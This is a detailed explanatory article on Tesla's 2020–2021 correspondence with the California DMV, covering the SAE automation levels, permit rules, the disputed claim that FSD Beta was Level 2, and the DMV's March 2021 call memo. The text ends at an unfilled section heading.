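# Tesla's 2020–2021 statements to the California DMV that Full Self-Driving Beta was a Level 2 system

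## The automation levels, California's permit rules and the release of the records

Full Self-Driving Beta (FSD Beta) is a test version of driving software that Tesla began giving to selected employees and customers in October 2020. In the following weeks, Tesla's lawyers wrote to the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for self-driving vehicles, that the software's main feature was driver assistance and would remain so after its full release. In March 2021 a DMV official noted after a call that Tesla's director of Autopilot software had said a public claim by Elon Musk, the chief executive, did not match "engineering reality". The website PlainSite obtained the letters, emails and notes through public records requests and published them in March and May 2021. The records drew attention because Tesla was charging $10,000 for "Full Self-Driving" and Musk was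 telling investors that the technology would turn Teslas into robotaxis that earned money. Axios concluded in *Tesla says "Full Self-Driving" software doesn't actually make cars autonomous* that the company was telling the authorities something different from what it told buyers and investors.

### The SAE levels

Regulators and carmakers sort driving automation on a scale from 0 to 5, which the engineering body SAE International publishes as standard J3016. California's rules in 2020 relied on the 2016 edition, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems*. The scale is based on the dynamic driving task (DDT), the moment-to-moment work of driving. The DDT includes steering, accelerating, braking, planning maneuvers, signaling, and object and event detection and response (OEDR), but not choosing a destination or route. OEDR means noticing something on the road,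 recognizing what it is and reacting to it.

At Level 0 a person does all the driving, even in a car with automatic emergency braking. At Level 1 the system handles either steering or speed, and at Level 2 it handles both at once while the driver completes the object and event detection and response (OEDR). From Level 3 upward the system performs the entire dynamic driving task (DDT), including the OEDR, while it is engaged. A Level 3 system still depends on a person to take over when it fails or reaches the limits of the conditions it was built for. A Level 4 system must handle those situations without a person's help, but it also works only within set conditions, such as one city center or dry freeways. A Level 5 system is not limited to set conditions.

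Suppose a car is driving itself down a city street and a fire engine has stopped ahead, blocking the lane.

At Level 2, the driver must react. The system may well detect the fire engine and brake, since Level 2 features perform some object and event detection and response (OEDR). But they cannot recognize or respond to every object or event, and the system need not warn the driver when it encounters one it cannot handle. The driver therefore has to be watching already, notice that the car is not slowing, and brake or steer around the fire engine.

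At Level 3 the system must react, and the person behind the wheel need not have been watching the road. If the system cannot find a way past, it asks that person to take over, early enough for a typical person to respond, and keeps driving for at least several seconds in the meantime. SAE gives a very similar example, in which a Level 3 system in a freeway jam encounters emergency responders directing traffic off at an exit and hands the driving back to the person.

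At Level 4, the person in the driver's seat is a passenger. The system must react, and it must also bring the car to a safe stop if it can't continue and nobody takes over.

The standard describes levels as "assigned, rather than measured", because no set of tests can conclusively verify one. A Level 2 car that brakes for the fire engine nearly every time will look much like a Level 4 car on video. The level expresses what the manufacturer intends the feature to do, and the manufacturer normally assigns it from its own knowledge of the design and testing. Poor performance does not change the level, so a Level 5 system that gets stuck on one particular road is still Level 5. A regulator using this scale therefore depends heavily on what the company tells it, which is a large part of why the DMV was writing to Tesla's lawyers.

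### California's permit rules in 2020

The automation levels entered California law through DMV regulations. The California Legislature's *SB 1298* (2012), which created the state's regime for self-driving cars, did not mention them. It defined autonomous technology as technology that can drive a car without a person's "active physical control or monitoring", and an autonomous vehicle as one with such technology built in. It excluded cars with adaptive cruise control, lane keeping, parking assistance and similar aids, so long as those aids, alone or together, could not drive the car without a person's control or monitoring. The California Vehicle Code's *Section 38750* (2019) had the same definitions just before the events described here. The California DMV's regulations, *Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), tied the term "autonomous vehicle" to Levels 3, 4 and 5 of the 2016 standard.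 The Legislature did not write the levels into the statute until later in 2021.

A company that wanted to try out an autonomous vehicle on public roads needed a testing permit. It had to show that it could pay $5 million in damages, test the cars under controlled conditions first, and give the DMV the identification number and license plate of every car. A test driver had to sit in the driver's seat, monitor the car and be able to take over at once. (A separate permit covered testing with nobody inside, for Levels 4 and 5 only.)

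Each test driver had to be an employee, contractor or "designee" of the manufacturer, which had to give the DMV the driver's name and license number. Drivers needed three years with a license, no more than one violation point, no at-fault crash that had injured or killed someone, and ten years without a conviction for driving drunk or drugged. They also had to complete the manufacturer's training program, which had to include time behind the wheel with an experienced driver and practice in recovering from hazardous situations.

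Under the permit, the company had ten days to report any collision that caused injury, death or property damage. Once a year it also had to report its disengagements, meaning each time the technology failed or safety required the test driver to switch it off and take over. For each one, the company had to tell the California DMV the type of road, the cause in plain language, and who or what had started the disengagement. It also had to report how many miles each car had driven in autonomous mode each month. The DMV publishes these reports, and reporters and rivals use them as a rough measure of who is making progress.

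A manufacturer needed a deployment permit, which was harder to get, to make autonomous vehicles available to the general public. It had to state the conditions in which the cars were designed to drive themselves and certify that they could not do so outside those conditions. It also had to equip the cars with a recorder that kept sensor data from the 30 seconds before a collision, submit a plan for educating buyers, and summarize its road tests, including miles driven and collisions. The DMV then had to satisfy itself that the cars were safe.

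None of these duties applied to a Level 2 car. If FSD Beta was Level 2, Tesla could send it over the air to customers in California without training them, checking their driving records or giving their names to the DMV. These rules did not require Tesla to report crashes or count disengagements, and it could later release the software to every owner without a permit. If FSD Beta was Level 3 or higher, the customers' cars would have been test vehicles, and Tesla would have had to rebuild the whole program. Resale would also have been restricted, because the DMV allowed companies to transfer a used test vehicle only to another permit holder, a dismantler, or a museum, school or research institution.

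A company that called its system Level 2 to avoid the permit rules gave up the right to sell it as self-driving. The California DMV barred manufacturers from advertising a car as autonomous unless it met the definition and the company held a permit. The ban extended to any wording likely to make "a reasonably prudent person" believe the car was autonomous.

A company also could not make its system Level 2 merely by telling someone to watch the road. The DMV's definition of a test vehicle expressly covered cars that need continuous human supervision, and the classification did not change if a company's employee, contractor or designee was monitoring the car. Otherwise every prototype with a safety driver would have been exempt. Bryant Walker Smith, a legal scholar of automated driving, applied this point to Tesla in *California's AV Testing Rules Apply to Tesla's "FSD"* (2021). He observed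 that Tesla told its beta drivers to keep their hands on the wheel and be ready to act immediately, which is much the same role that the Legislature had given to test drivers. The DMV has since changed its definition. Under its *Order to Adopt Article 3.7 Regulations*, a vehicle can count as autonomous if its maker designed it "with the goal of" operating at Level 3 or above, but the rules that Tesla faced in 2020 did not include those words.

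### FSD Beta and the DMV's earlier questions

Tesla already sold a driver-assistance system called Autopilot, which kept a car in its lane and at a set distance from the traffic ahead. The Full Self-Driving package was an add-on that cost $10,000 by spring 2021. According to the Los Angeles Times' *DMV probing whether Tesla violates state regulations with self-driving claims* (2021), Tesla advertised that a car with the package could change lanes, take highway exits, and stop at traffic lights and stop signs on its own. The Verge Today reported that Tesla launched FSD Beta in October 2020 for owners in its Early Access Program. FSD Beta was meant to add city driving, which the package still lacked, through a feature called Autosteer on City Streets that steered the car along ordinary streets and through intersections. Buying the package did not give an owner access to this feature, because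 Tesla was testing it with a small group it had picked.

The DMV had already been asking about Tesla's features for some time. Axios traced the pressure to late 2019, when the agency was seeking details of the technology and reminding Tesla that it had no deployment permit. A Tesla enthusiast who posts as diplomat33 arranged emails dating back to 2018 into a timeline, which another forum's members reproduced in *Tesla's FSD development (or lack of) and communications*. On October 1, 2018, the DMV asked Tesla why it had sent no disengagement report although it held testing permits. That December, Tesla demonstrated Smart Summon, which moves a car through a parking lot to its owner, and three days later the DMV told the company it had concerns. In April 2019, the DMV asked about the self-driving rides Tesla had given at an investor event. It sent a formal letter about Smart Summon in March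 2020, and at the end of April the two sides were arranging to discuss a coming feature for traffic lights and stop signs.

Tesla held testing permits and listed specific cars under them, but kept the software in its customers' cars outside them. It reported few autonomous miles to California. Electrek's *Tesla's communications with DMV over Full Self-Driving are released* gives the company's explanation that it tested its autonomous system on private roads in California, and on public and private roads in states that did not require such reports.

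Most of the later correspondence was between Eric Williams, an associate general counsel at Tesla who handled regulatory matters, and Miguel Acosta, chief of the DMV's Autonomous Vehicles Branch. Williams answered Acosta's questions on Tesla's behalf. Acosta also wrote the notes of the March 2021 call, which CJ Moore, the director of Autopilot software, joined to speak for the engineers.

### How the records became public

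PlainSite is a website that collects and publishes legal documents. Its founder, Aaron Greenspan, was a persistent critic of Tesla and was in litigation with Musk. He had also disclosed that he owned put options on Tesla's stock, which gain value when the share price falls. This financial interest is a fair reason to be careful with his commentary, but it matters much less for the documents, which came from the DMV's files.

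In October 2020, the month of the launch, Marshall (2020), in *California DMV + Tesla Full Self-Driving*, also requested that year's DMV records on Autopilot and Full Self-Driving. The agency released some in November and withheld others to protect legal advice and internal deliberation. The request covered records only up to October 22, so it missed the letters in which Tesla set out its position on City Streets.

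PlainSite published those letters in early March 2021, together with about a year of other correspondence. The *Los Angeles Times* ran a story about them by Russ Mitchell, which DarinCT copied to an owners' forum, in *FSD Update*, at five in the morning on March 9. At 1:30 that afternoon, Acosta and three colleagues began their call with Williams, Moore and two others from Tesla. The timing affects how far readers can rely on the notes, because Tesla's side had every reason to know by then that what it told the DMV could end up in the press.

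On April 12 Greenspan asked the DMV for all notes, memoranda and emails about any phone call between Williams and Acosta in March. The request was narrow enough to suggest that he already had some idea such a call had taken place. Jae Ahn, a DMV attorney, replied with records on May 6, and PlainSite put them online the same day. Ahn's covering letter, the California DMV's *Public Records Act Request* (2021), introduces Acosta's memo of the call, a few short emails, and a follow-up letter that Acosta sent to Williams on April 21. That was nine days after Greenspan's request, so the DMV already had the request when it wrote the letter.

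Many reports named the wrong law as the basis for the records' release. *Tesla Informs Regulator That Level 5 Autonomous Driving Unachievable By Year End*, which drew on Reuters, credited the federal Freedom of Information Act. That act covers federal agencies, but the DMV is a state agency. Ahn's letter cites the California Public Records Act throughout, including for everything the DMV withheld.

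Ahn withheld emails among DMV lawyers, program staff and senior officials on the ground that disclosure would discourage candid discussion. Ahn also withheld preliminary drafts that concerned "potential regulatory and administrative actions". Acosta, who had written the memo, was the official responsible for the decision to withhold these records. The public file therefore contains Tesla's statements to the DMV and the DMV's replies, but very little about what DMV officials thought of Tesla's answers.

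The DMV also blacked out the memo's sentence about Musk's tweet and engineering reality, but the black bar apparently covered the words without removing them from the file. Jalopnik's *Elon's Tweet Does Not Match Engineering Reality* showed the redacted paragraph with the hidden sentence just below it.

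## Tesla's letters of late 2020 and the dispute over their Level 2 claim

Between November 20 and December 28, 2020, Eric Williams sent Miguel Acosta three letters setting out Tesla's position on FSD Beta. Lawyers for Briggs Matsko, a California Tesla owner who sued the company over its self-driving claims, quoted all three at length in Cotchett, Pitre & McCarthy's *Class Action Complaint* (2022). They were trying to show that Tesla had deceived its customers, but the key passages they quoted match those reporters had taken from the PlainSite file a year and a half earlier.

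### November 20: the pilot version

Soon after the October launch, the DMV asked Tesla to explain immediately what FSD Beta did. According to Zeus News' *Tesla Admits Current 'Full Self-Driving Beta' Will Always Be a Level 2*, the agency wanted to be sure Tesla was not testing anything that needed a permit on California roads.

Williams replied on November 20 that City Streets "continues to firmly root the vehicle in SAE Level 2 capability" and did not make the car autonomous under the DMV's definition. His main reason was that the system's object and event detection and response (OEDR) was limited. He listed things it could not recognize or respond to: static objects and debris, emergency vehicles, construction zones, large uncontrolled intersections, anything hidden from view, bad weather, "complicated or adversarial vehicles" in the car's path, and unmapped roads. The driver therefore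 remained responsible for OEDR, and also had to watch the system and correct its mistakes.

Williams added that in some situations the driver would have to step in without any alert from the system. The system monitored the driver's participation by, among other things, sensing force on the steering wheel, and it switched off if the driver did not respond.

The reply follows the J3016 definition of Level 2 almost element by element. Incomplete object and event detection and response (OEDR) rules out Level 3 and everything above it. The missing alerts also rule out Level 3, because a Level 3 system has to ask the person to take over. Williams plainly wrote with the standard in mind, but the list is also concrete evidence about the car. It shows that in November 2020 Tesla knew customers were driving in cities with software that it would not trust to handle a stopped fire engine. Matsko's lawyers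 went further and treated the letter as an admission that the system was nowhere near full autonomy, though Williams gave no estimate of how far away that was.

### December 14: the final release

The November letter dealt with the software as it stood and left open what Tesla planned to do with it. Acosta therefore asked what Tesla intended City Streets to do in its "final release" to the public, a question that EV Pulse's *Tesla's "Full Self-Driving" City Streets function* reproduces. He also asked which of the limitations in the November letter would remain. According to Ars Technica (2021), the DMV wanted to know whether Tesla planned to relax its requirement for human supervision once everyone had the software.

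On December 14 Williams answered that Tesla expected the functionality to stay "largely unchanged". Tesla would keep refining the feature, but it did not expect "significant enhancements in OEDR" or any other change that would make the system perform the whole dynamic driving task (DDT). He concluded that a final release "will continue to be an SAE Level 2, advanced driver-assistance feature". Tesla would develop what he called "true autonomous features", meaning Level 3 and above, in stages. It would not release them to the general public until it had validated them and obtained any required permits.

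Tesla had also just added 88 people to the pilot, 25 of them from outside the company. The pilot now had about 200 participants, 54 of whom did not work for Tesla. According to Williams, quoted in The Deep Dive's *Documents Reveal Tesla Admits FSD Not Autonomous, To "Remain Largely Unchanged"*, staff phoned each outside participant before the update, described how the car would behave, and confirmed that the person understood a driver's responsibilities. This was much less preparation than the behind-the-wheel training that a testing permit required.

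Matsko's lawyers compared this letter with a Business Insider interview, published on December 5, in which Musk said he was "extremely confident, 100%" that Tesla would have Level 5 the following year. Musk and Williams could both have been right only if Tesla expected to reach Level 5 with something other than the City Streets feature Williams described. Ars Technica observed that a 2021 deadline left little time to develop, test and validate Level 5 software, so customers would naturally assume that the beta was an early version of it.

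### December 28: the disengagement report

Williams wrote the third letter because Tesla held a testing permit and had to report its disengagements. The California DMV (2020) form covers the year from December through November, so Tesla's 2020 report would have had to include the first weeks of FSD Beta if customers' cars had counted as autonomous test vehicles.

Tesla reported none. Williams explained that it "did not test any vehicles on public roads in California in autonomous mode". To support this, he called the whole Full Self-Driving package "representative of SAE L2" and went through its features, from lane changes and parking to the upcoming City Streets. He wrote that none of them, "singularly or collectively", was autonomous or made the car autonomous, including the limited pilot release of City Streets. He left room for change, using the word "currently" twice and noting that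 Tesla had designed the features to become more capable through software updates.

Matsko's lawyers date this letter December 28 in the body of the complaint and December 14 in a footnote. December 28 is right, since the Los Angeles Times story that DarinCT reposted and a Car and Driver article quoted by Gruber (2021) both give that date. The footnote comes directly after the citation of the real December 14 letter, so the lawyers probably copied that date by mistake.

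All three letters are considered statements from a company lawyer to the official in charge of permits, so Tesla could not dismiss them as careless remarks. They are very good evidence of what Tesla told the state and which weaknesses it knew about. They are weaker evidence that Level 2 was the correct label, because Tesla gained a great deal from that label and Williams had every reason to describe the software in terms that fitted it. His forecast about the final release deserves the least weight, because Tesla could change its plans later even if he had described them accurately.

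### Widen and Koopman's argument for Level 4

In September 2021 William Widen, who teaches law at the University of Miami, and Philip Koopman, who works on autonomous vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University, argued that Tesla had the level wrong. Early that month Koopman (2021) had written in *Is Tesla Full Self Driving Level 2, or Level 4?* that he saw no way for FSD to be both. He argued that if Tesla intended FSD always to need a supervising driver, it was Level 2, and advertising that led customers to expect more could get the company into trouble. If Tesla intended FSD to eventually drive without a supervising driver, it was already Level 4, and the rules for testing such systems applied.

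Three weeks later, he and Widen classified FSD Beta as Level 4 in JURIST's *Do Tesla FSD Beta Releases Violate Public Road Testing Regulations?* They relied on section 8.2 of the 2021 edition of J3016, under which a feature's level "corresponds to the feature's production design intent", or what the manufacturer wants the finished product to do. Under the same section, it is incorrect to call a feature Level 2 just because a test driver has to supervise it, if the manufacturer is designing it for Level 4. A robotaxi prototype is therefore Level 4 from its first day on the road, even with a safety driver.

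For Tesla's intent, Widen and Koopman went to the company's own description of Full Self-Driving. Tesla wrote that it had designed the system to make trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat". They compared this description with the Level 4 definition phrase by phrase:

| What Level 4 requires | Tesla's words |
|---|---|
| Sustained operation | "short and long distance trips" |
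| Operation within set conditions | "almost all circumstances" |
| The system does all the driving | "no action required" |
| The system reaches a safe state after a failure | "no action required" |
| Nobody expects a person to step in | "no action required" |
| Design intent | "designed to be able to conduct" |

They added that if Tesla did expect the person to handle failures, the system would drop only to Level 3, and California would still treat the car as autonomous.

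The match is close, but the passage is mostly about the future. Tesla was describing hardware that cars would need "in the future", and it said unsupervised use would depend on billions of miles of experience and on regulators' approval. The passage is good evidence that Tesla hoped to make these cars drive themselves, but weaker evidence that City Streets was the feature that would do it. Misleading marketing is also a poor guide to what a company is building, and the California DMV found that Tesla had used the term "Full Self-Driving Capability" misleadingly (*DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law*, 2025).

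Widen and Koopman also pointed to videos in which beta testers drove as if they were validating a Level 4 system, sometimes with alarming results. Such driving is a serious safety concern, but by their own theory the manufacturer's intent determines the level, regardless of how drivers use the system.

### Whether Tesla called the beta Level 2

Widen and Koopman did not think the letters refuted their argument. They believed Williams had worded them to leave Tesla flexibility, and they found no unambiguous statement that the beta was Level 2. They took "firmly root" to mean that Tesla's path to Level 4 started at Level 2. They noted that the December 14 letter was about a final release, which Tesla might never make if it kept the software in beta indefinitely. They also thought Tesla's promise not to "deploy" autonomous features without a permit might not cover testing them.

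This part of their case is wrong. They quoted only the first half of the November sentence. In the second half, Williams denied that City Streets made the car autonomous under the DMV's definition, which began at Level 3. Their essay also does not discuss the December 28 letter, in which he called the whole package "representative of" Level 2 and said that nothing in it, including the pilot, was autonomous. "Representative of" is an odd phrase, but Tesla was clearly not telling the DMV in that letter that the beta was Level 3 or 4.

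Tesla kept to this position. In March 2021 its representatives told the DMV that they were still "firmly in L2", according to the memo *Tesla AP City Streets Update* (Acosta, 2021), which had been public for more than four months when the essay appeared. In a filing with California's utilities commission, Tesla (2026) still described the cars in its ride service as equipped with driver assistance, and Electrek reported that the company explicitly acknowledged using a Level 2 system. That filing is about much later software, so it shows only that Tesla kept using the same label.

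Widen and Koopman's treatment of the December 14 letter also conflicts with their own theory. If the intended final product determines a test version's level, then Tesla's plan for the final release of City Streets is the evidence they needed. Acosta asked for that plan, and Williams answered that the final release would be Level 2. Widen and Koopman could reply that they don't believe him, or that the feature under test was really "Full Self-Driving", of which City Streets was one stage. But they can't dismiss his answer on the grounds that it was about the final release.

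Widen and Koopman's fallback argument was that any statement calling the beta Level 2 would be incorrect. This is their better argument, and it depends on what counts as the feature. J3016 assigns a level to each feature, so one car can have several. Williams treated City Streets as a complete feature and expected autonomy to come from later ones, while Widen and Koopman treated FSD as a single feature that Tesla had not finished. It is hard to say where one feature ends and another begins when a company keeps rewriting the same software and sending it to the same cars.

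### Smith's functional and aspirational levels

Bryant Walker Smith, in his essay on California's testing rules, agreed with each side in part. He distinguished a system's functional level, which is what the developer assumes it can do now, from its aspirational level, which is what the developer hopes it will eventually do. Smith accepted that FSD was functionally driver assistance, because it plainly needed an attentive driver, but he thought it was aspirationally an automated driving system. The name described Tesla's goal, with "beta" indicating the stage Tesla had reached.

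He also noticed that section 8.2 was difficult to use against Tesla because the edition of J3016 cited in the DMV's regulations did not contain the sentence about test vehicles, which SAE added later. That sentence was the clearest text for Widen and Koopman's argument, though the 2016 edition already gave their general approach some support by tying levels to the manufacturer's intent.

Smith relied instead on the statute's test, which is whether technology has the "capability" to drive without a person's control or monitoring. He wrote that a system under development arguably has that capability already but cannot yet use it safely, which is why the developer puts a human in the seat. He offered an admittedly imperfect comparison with children, some of whom can drive a car, though perhaps not safely.

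He had made a similar argument in 2016 against Uber, which was testing cars in California without complying with the testing rules. At the time he did not put Tesla's Autopilot in the same class. Uber called its cars self-driving and had them on the road to develop the technology, while Tesla's owners were mostly using theirs for ordinary travel. Owners still used their cars that way in 2021, but Tesla had adopted the self-driving name and was choosing customers to run unfinished software. Musk had explained the public beta by saying that it was "impossible to test all hardware configs in all conditions with internal QA".

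If safety does not count toward capability, much ordinary driver assistance might qualify as autonomous technology, so Smith needs the developer's goal to limit the category. He was also less certain than his essay's title suggests. In March 2021 he told the Los Angeles Times that the statute's wording could justify either requiring a permit or letting Tesla operate without one. The essay ends by calling it "reasonable" and "prudent" for the DMV to apply the testing rules, which leaves room for the agency to decide otherwise.

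Tesla regarded Smith as hostile. Futurism reports that the company complained to Acosta about bias among the DMV's outside advisers, who included Smith. Stanford CIS's *Elon Musk's self-driving Tesla lies are finally catching up to him* notes that Smith later served as the DMV's expert witness against Tesla. But anyone can check the public texts his argument uses, and his view that FSD was functionally Level 2 helped Tesla.

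### The defense of the Level 2 label

Williams was answering questions about City Streets, and he never wrote that Tesla had given up on autonomy. Some critics missed this. Ed Niedermeyer, a prominent Tesla skeptic, took the letters to mean that "Full Self-Driving" would never be self-driving, which Ars Technica wrote "might not be quite fair to Tesla". Electrek argued that the levels are mainly about who is responsible for the driving. Everything Tesla had released left that responsibility with the driver and was therefore Level 2. The company often changed what the Full Self-Driving package contained and could later add a feature that took over that responsibility.

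The Level 2 label also described the driver's job correctly. Whatever Tesla hoped the software would do in a few years, a driver approaching a construction zone with FSD Beta engaged had to watch the road and be ready to steer, and it would have been dangerous to tell that driver the car was Level 4.

Musk's own account of the plan complicates this defense. In April 2019 he told investors that Tesla would first make its self-driving system "feature complete", then improve it until the person in the car did not need to pay attention, and then convince regulators that it was reliable enough. Electrek identified City Streets as the piece that would make the package feature complete. On this plan, Tesla would improve the software that customers were already testing until they no longer had to supervise it, rather than build a separate autonomous product later.

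That is better evidence for Widen and Koopman than the marketing page, because it concerns how Tesla meant to get from one level to the next. It is also hard to reconcile with Williams's statement that Tesla expected no significant improvement in OEDR before the final release. Ars Technica concluded that Tesla, in its letters, seemed to accept that autonomy would take more than gradual improvement of the existing software. That is close to the view of Tesla's rival Waymo and contrary to Musk's. Williams may have been describing only the next release, and Musk the ones after it. The letters do not make this clear, and Williams did not explain it when the DMV asked about the "final release."

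### Why the label decided the legal result

California's rules had no category between driver assistance and autonomy. The DMV told Land Line, a trucking magazine, that it did not regulate Level 2 systems. The permit rules did not apply to the beta if the feature being tested was City Streets and its final release would be Level 2. If the feature was an unfinished Level 4 system, the customers' cars were autonomous vehicles and Tesla was breaking the rules.

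The critics disagreed about which rules applied to the beta. Smith thought Tesla had in effect designated its customers as test drivers, so it should follow the testing rules. Widen and Koopman read the DMV's regulations more strictly. They argued that a designee drives the manufacturer's cars, while these customers were driving their own, so the beta was a deployment rather than a test. Tesla appeared to have neither sought nor received a deployment permit. Widen and Koopman reported that the program had grown to about 2,000 testers, and thought the DMV would be justified in ordering Tesla to show why the DMV should not seek an injunction. In the abstract of their longer paper, *Autonomous Vehicle Regulation, Does Tesla's Full Self-Driving Beta Release Comply with Law?* (2021), they were more conciliatory and urged Tesla and the DMV to work together to qualify the testers.

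Tesla's Level 2 claim depended on the company's intentions. Widen and Koopman (2022), in *Autonomous Vehicle Regulation & Trust*, proposed that lawmakers rethink their reliance on J3016 and instead distinguish test platforms from production vehicles. Under that distinction, the DMV could have asked whether Tesla was using public roads to finish developing its software, which Tesla had already called a beta.

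## The DMV's notes of its March 2021 call with Tesla, and the public reaction

By March 2021 Williams had told the DMV in writing that City Streets would remain a Level 2 feature, while Musk had told investors to expect Level 5 by the end of the year. In a half-hour call on March 9, the DMV asked CJ Moore, Tesla's director of Autopilot software, about Musk's forecast. Acosta summarized the call that day in a memo, which the California DMV (2021) released in May. Nathan Gargiulo, Jennifer Berry and Emily Bisnett joined Acosta for the DMV, and Alex Cobern and Beth Mykytiuk joined Williams and Moore for Tesla.

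### The pilot in March 2021

Tesla reported that the pilot had 824 vehicles, 753 driven by employees and 71 by other people. The participants lived in 37 states, with most in California. They had driven just over 153,000 miles with City Streets, or about 186 miles per car. The pilot had about 200 participants in mid-December, including 54 from outside the company, so almost all of its fourfold growth since then came from adding employees.

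Six weeks before the call, Musk had given investors a different impression by recommending videos of "our public beta" and saying it had almost 1,000 people in it, according to Rev's *Tesla, Inc. TSLA Q4 2020 Earnings Call Transcript* (2021). The number was roughly right, but fewer than one in eleven of the cars in Acosta's notes belonged to the public.

Tesla planned to expand the pilot to about 1,600 by the end of that week. Acosta noted a March 5 tweet in which Musk said that the program would double and that it would grow to ten times that size with the next version. Acosta wrote that any further growth would have to be "aligned with Elon Musk". Musk claimed that month that the beta had reached about 2,000 owners, according to International Business Times. That was a quarter more than Tesla had told the DMV to expect.

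The new testers would include people existing testers had referred. Tesla would vet them using insurance telematics, which is data their cars had recorded about their driving. Tesla had phoned each earlier participant to explain the feature's limits, but it was preparing a video for the next 800 or so. The video was still unfinished days before the expansion.

The officials also asked about a tweet from that day in which Musk wrote that a car would download the latest beta as soon as it connected to wifi, "assuming user approves warning and agrees to drive carefully". Tesla's representatives said they could not comment on the specifics of the download button. The DMV was thus following the program partly through Musk's Twitter account.

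Moore told the officials that Tesla tracked every "disengagement", his term for each time the feature failed or was switched off. Staff collected video of each one, labeled it and used it to improve the software. Because Tesla classed the cars as Level 2, it did not have to report these counts.

### Musk's forecasts and Moore's answer

Musk had been predicting full autonomy for years, and in the months before the call he became very specific. At an award ceremony in Germany in December 2020, he said he was "extremely confident" that Tesla would achieve it and release it to customers the next year. When the interviewer asked whether he meant Level 5, Musk nodded and answered "Yes, yes", according to NBC Bay Area. He qualified the prediction for regulation but not for the technology, saying he expected only "some jurisdictions" to allow full autonomy in 2021, as Electrek's *Elon Musk is 'extremely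 confident' Tesla will release full autonomy* reported.

On the January 27 earnings call, Musk said he was "highly confident" that the car would drive itself more reliably than a human that year. He said that a car people used for 12 hours a week might be used for 60 as a robotaxi, and suggested that even doubling its usefulness could justify valuing Tesla at around $1 trillion. When asked why he was confident of Level 5 in 2021, he cited Tesla's technical plans and how much the software improved between beta versions.

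The DMV asked Moore to address this messaging "from an engineering perspective". Acosta recorded in the notes, "Elon's tweet does not match engineering reality per CJ." Acosta also wrote that Tesla was currently at Level 2 and that moving to higher levels would take about one or two million miles per driver interaction. Tesla indicated that Musk was extrapolating from rates of improvement when he spoke about Level 5, and it could not say whether it would reach Level 5 by the end of the year at those rates.

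The remark about extrapolation fairly describes what Musk had told investors. Tesla's representatives did not dispute how he had arrived at the forecast, but they would not vouch for the result, nor did they rule it out. A headline saying Tesla had told the regulator that Level 5 was "unachievable" by year end therefore went further than Acosta's notes do.

It is unclear which tweet Acosta meant. The DMV's question was about Musk's "messaging", and the two tweets that Acosta mentions elsewhere in the memo concern the size of the beta and the download button. Jalopnik suggested the button tweet or a similar one from March 6, but said it was hard to know. Neither tweet made a claim about Level 5 that an engineer could contradict. Engadget's *Tesla told the California DMV Elon Musk exaggerated Full Self-Driving timeline* connected the question to the January earnings call, which was not a tweet.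 According to the Los Angeles Times' *Tesla engineer told California DMV that Elon Musk overstated self-driving capability*, Musk had also tweeted about full autonomy early that year. Acosta may have meant one of those tweets, or used "tweet" loosely for everything Musk had been saying. Whichever he meant, he was talking about Level 5 by the end of 2021, because that was what the DMV had asked about.

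### One or two million miles

The pilot covered less than a sixth of a million miles in total. Even if nobody had touched the controls, the pilot would have shown very little about a system meant to go a million miles between interactions.

Statisticians use the "rule of three" for such cases. If an event has not happened in *n* miles, its true rate is, with 95% confidence, below about 3/*n* per mile. If interventions came at random, once per 51,000 miles on average, the expected number in 153,000 miles would be three, and the chance of seeing none would be e⁻³, or about 5%. So 153,000 miles without an intervention would have shown only that interventions were rarer than about one per 51,000 miles. To show a rate below one per million miles, Tesla would have needed about three million miles without an intervention, and for one per two million, about six million. A single intervention would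 have raised the first figure to roughly 4.7 million.

Tesla could have collected that many miles in 2021. If the pilot had grown to the 16,000 or so cars that Musk's tweet implied, and each had driven the same 186 miles, the total would have been about three million. (Tesla kept replacing the software, though, and miles driven on an old version are weaker evidence about a new one.) Driving them without interventions would have been harder. Input wrote that early testers' videos showed people frequently having to step in. *Tesla Confesses to California DMV Self-Driving Tech is Overhyped* (Posky, 2021) pointed to a 13-minute video of version 8.2 in Oakland, full of close calls and bewildering decisions. People who post videos may pick their most dramatic drives, but Musk himself told investors that it was "more common than not" for his car to need no interventions, which means that some of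 his drives did need them. If he had stepped in on only one drive in ten, and each drive was ten miles long, that would be one intervention per 100 miles, ten thousand times as often as the lower of the two figures in the memo.

Musk's own target may have been similar. In January he said that the remaining work was to make the car "99.9999% reliable, with respect to an accident". He gave no unit, but if he meant miles, that is one accident per million miles. The memo's figure refers to driver interactions, which are far more common than accidents, and Acosta did not record what Tesla counted as an interaction. The memo's target is much stricter if it counts a driver taking the wheel to let another car merge, and not only one taking it to prevent a crash. Electrek's *Tesla is more cautious about Full Self-Driving timeline with regulators* called this target the most interesting thing in the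 memo and expressed hope that Tesla would publish its progress toward it.

The figure is also relevant to the dispute over the Level 2 label. J3016 assigns levels by design intent, so it contains no mileage threshold. On the call, however, Tesla treated the level as something its software would reach by improving. Its representatives added that the Autopilot team drove the cars every day and would know "well in advance of a potential release" if they were approaching Level 3 performance. This fits Musk's plan to improve the existing system until it no longer needed supervision, and gives some support to Widen and Koopman's view that FSD was one unfinished product.

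### How far to trust the notes

The memo is Acosta's paraphrase, not a transcript or a Tesla document, and Engadget correctly noted that it never quotes Moore directly. In the answer about Level 5, Acosta attributed only the sentence about engineering reality to Moore. Acosta attributed the remarks about extrapolation and the end of the year to "Tesla", and the mileage figure to no one, although several reporters credited Moore with the whole answer. "Engineering reality" may be Moore's phrase or Acosta's summary of a longer and more diplomatic reply.

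Several things suggest the memo is accurate. Acosta wrote it on the day of the call, for the DMV's own files, and had no obvious reason to misreport what Moore said. The next morning he emailed it to the three colleagues who had been on the call, any of whom could have corrected it. The released records contain no correction, but this is only weak evidence of the memo's accuracy because the DMV withheld other internal emails.

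Acosta wrote "per CJ", which ordinarily means "according to CJ", so he was reporting what he understood Moore to have told him, though he may have chosen the words himself. The DMV's redaction gives some support to the other reading, that the sentence was Acosta's own conclusion. The agency justified the redaction by the privilege that protects internal deliberation, which would more naturally cover an official's opinion than a record of what someone outside the agency told him.

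Matsko's lawyers at Cotchett, Pitre & McCarthy wrote that the DMV apparently "tried but failed to redact" this sentence. The evidence supports them, since the DMV confirmed in its covering letter that it had blacked out part of the memo, and the text of the released file still contains the sentence. The press coverage is also consistent with a failed redaction. Engadget and Electrek both quoted the paragraph starting from "Tesla is at Level 2 currently", as someone who saw only the visible text would, while other outlets printed the hidden words.

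### The DMV's letter of April 21

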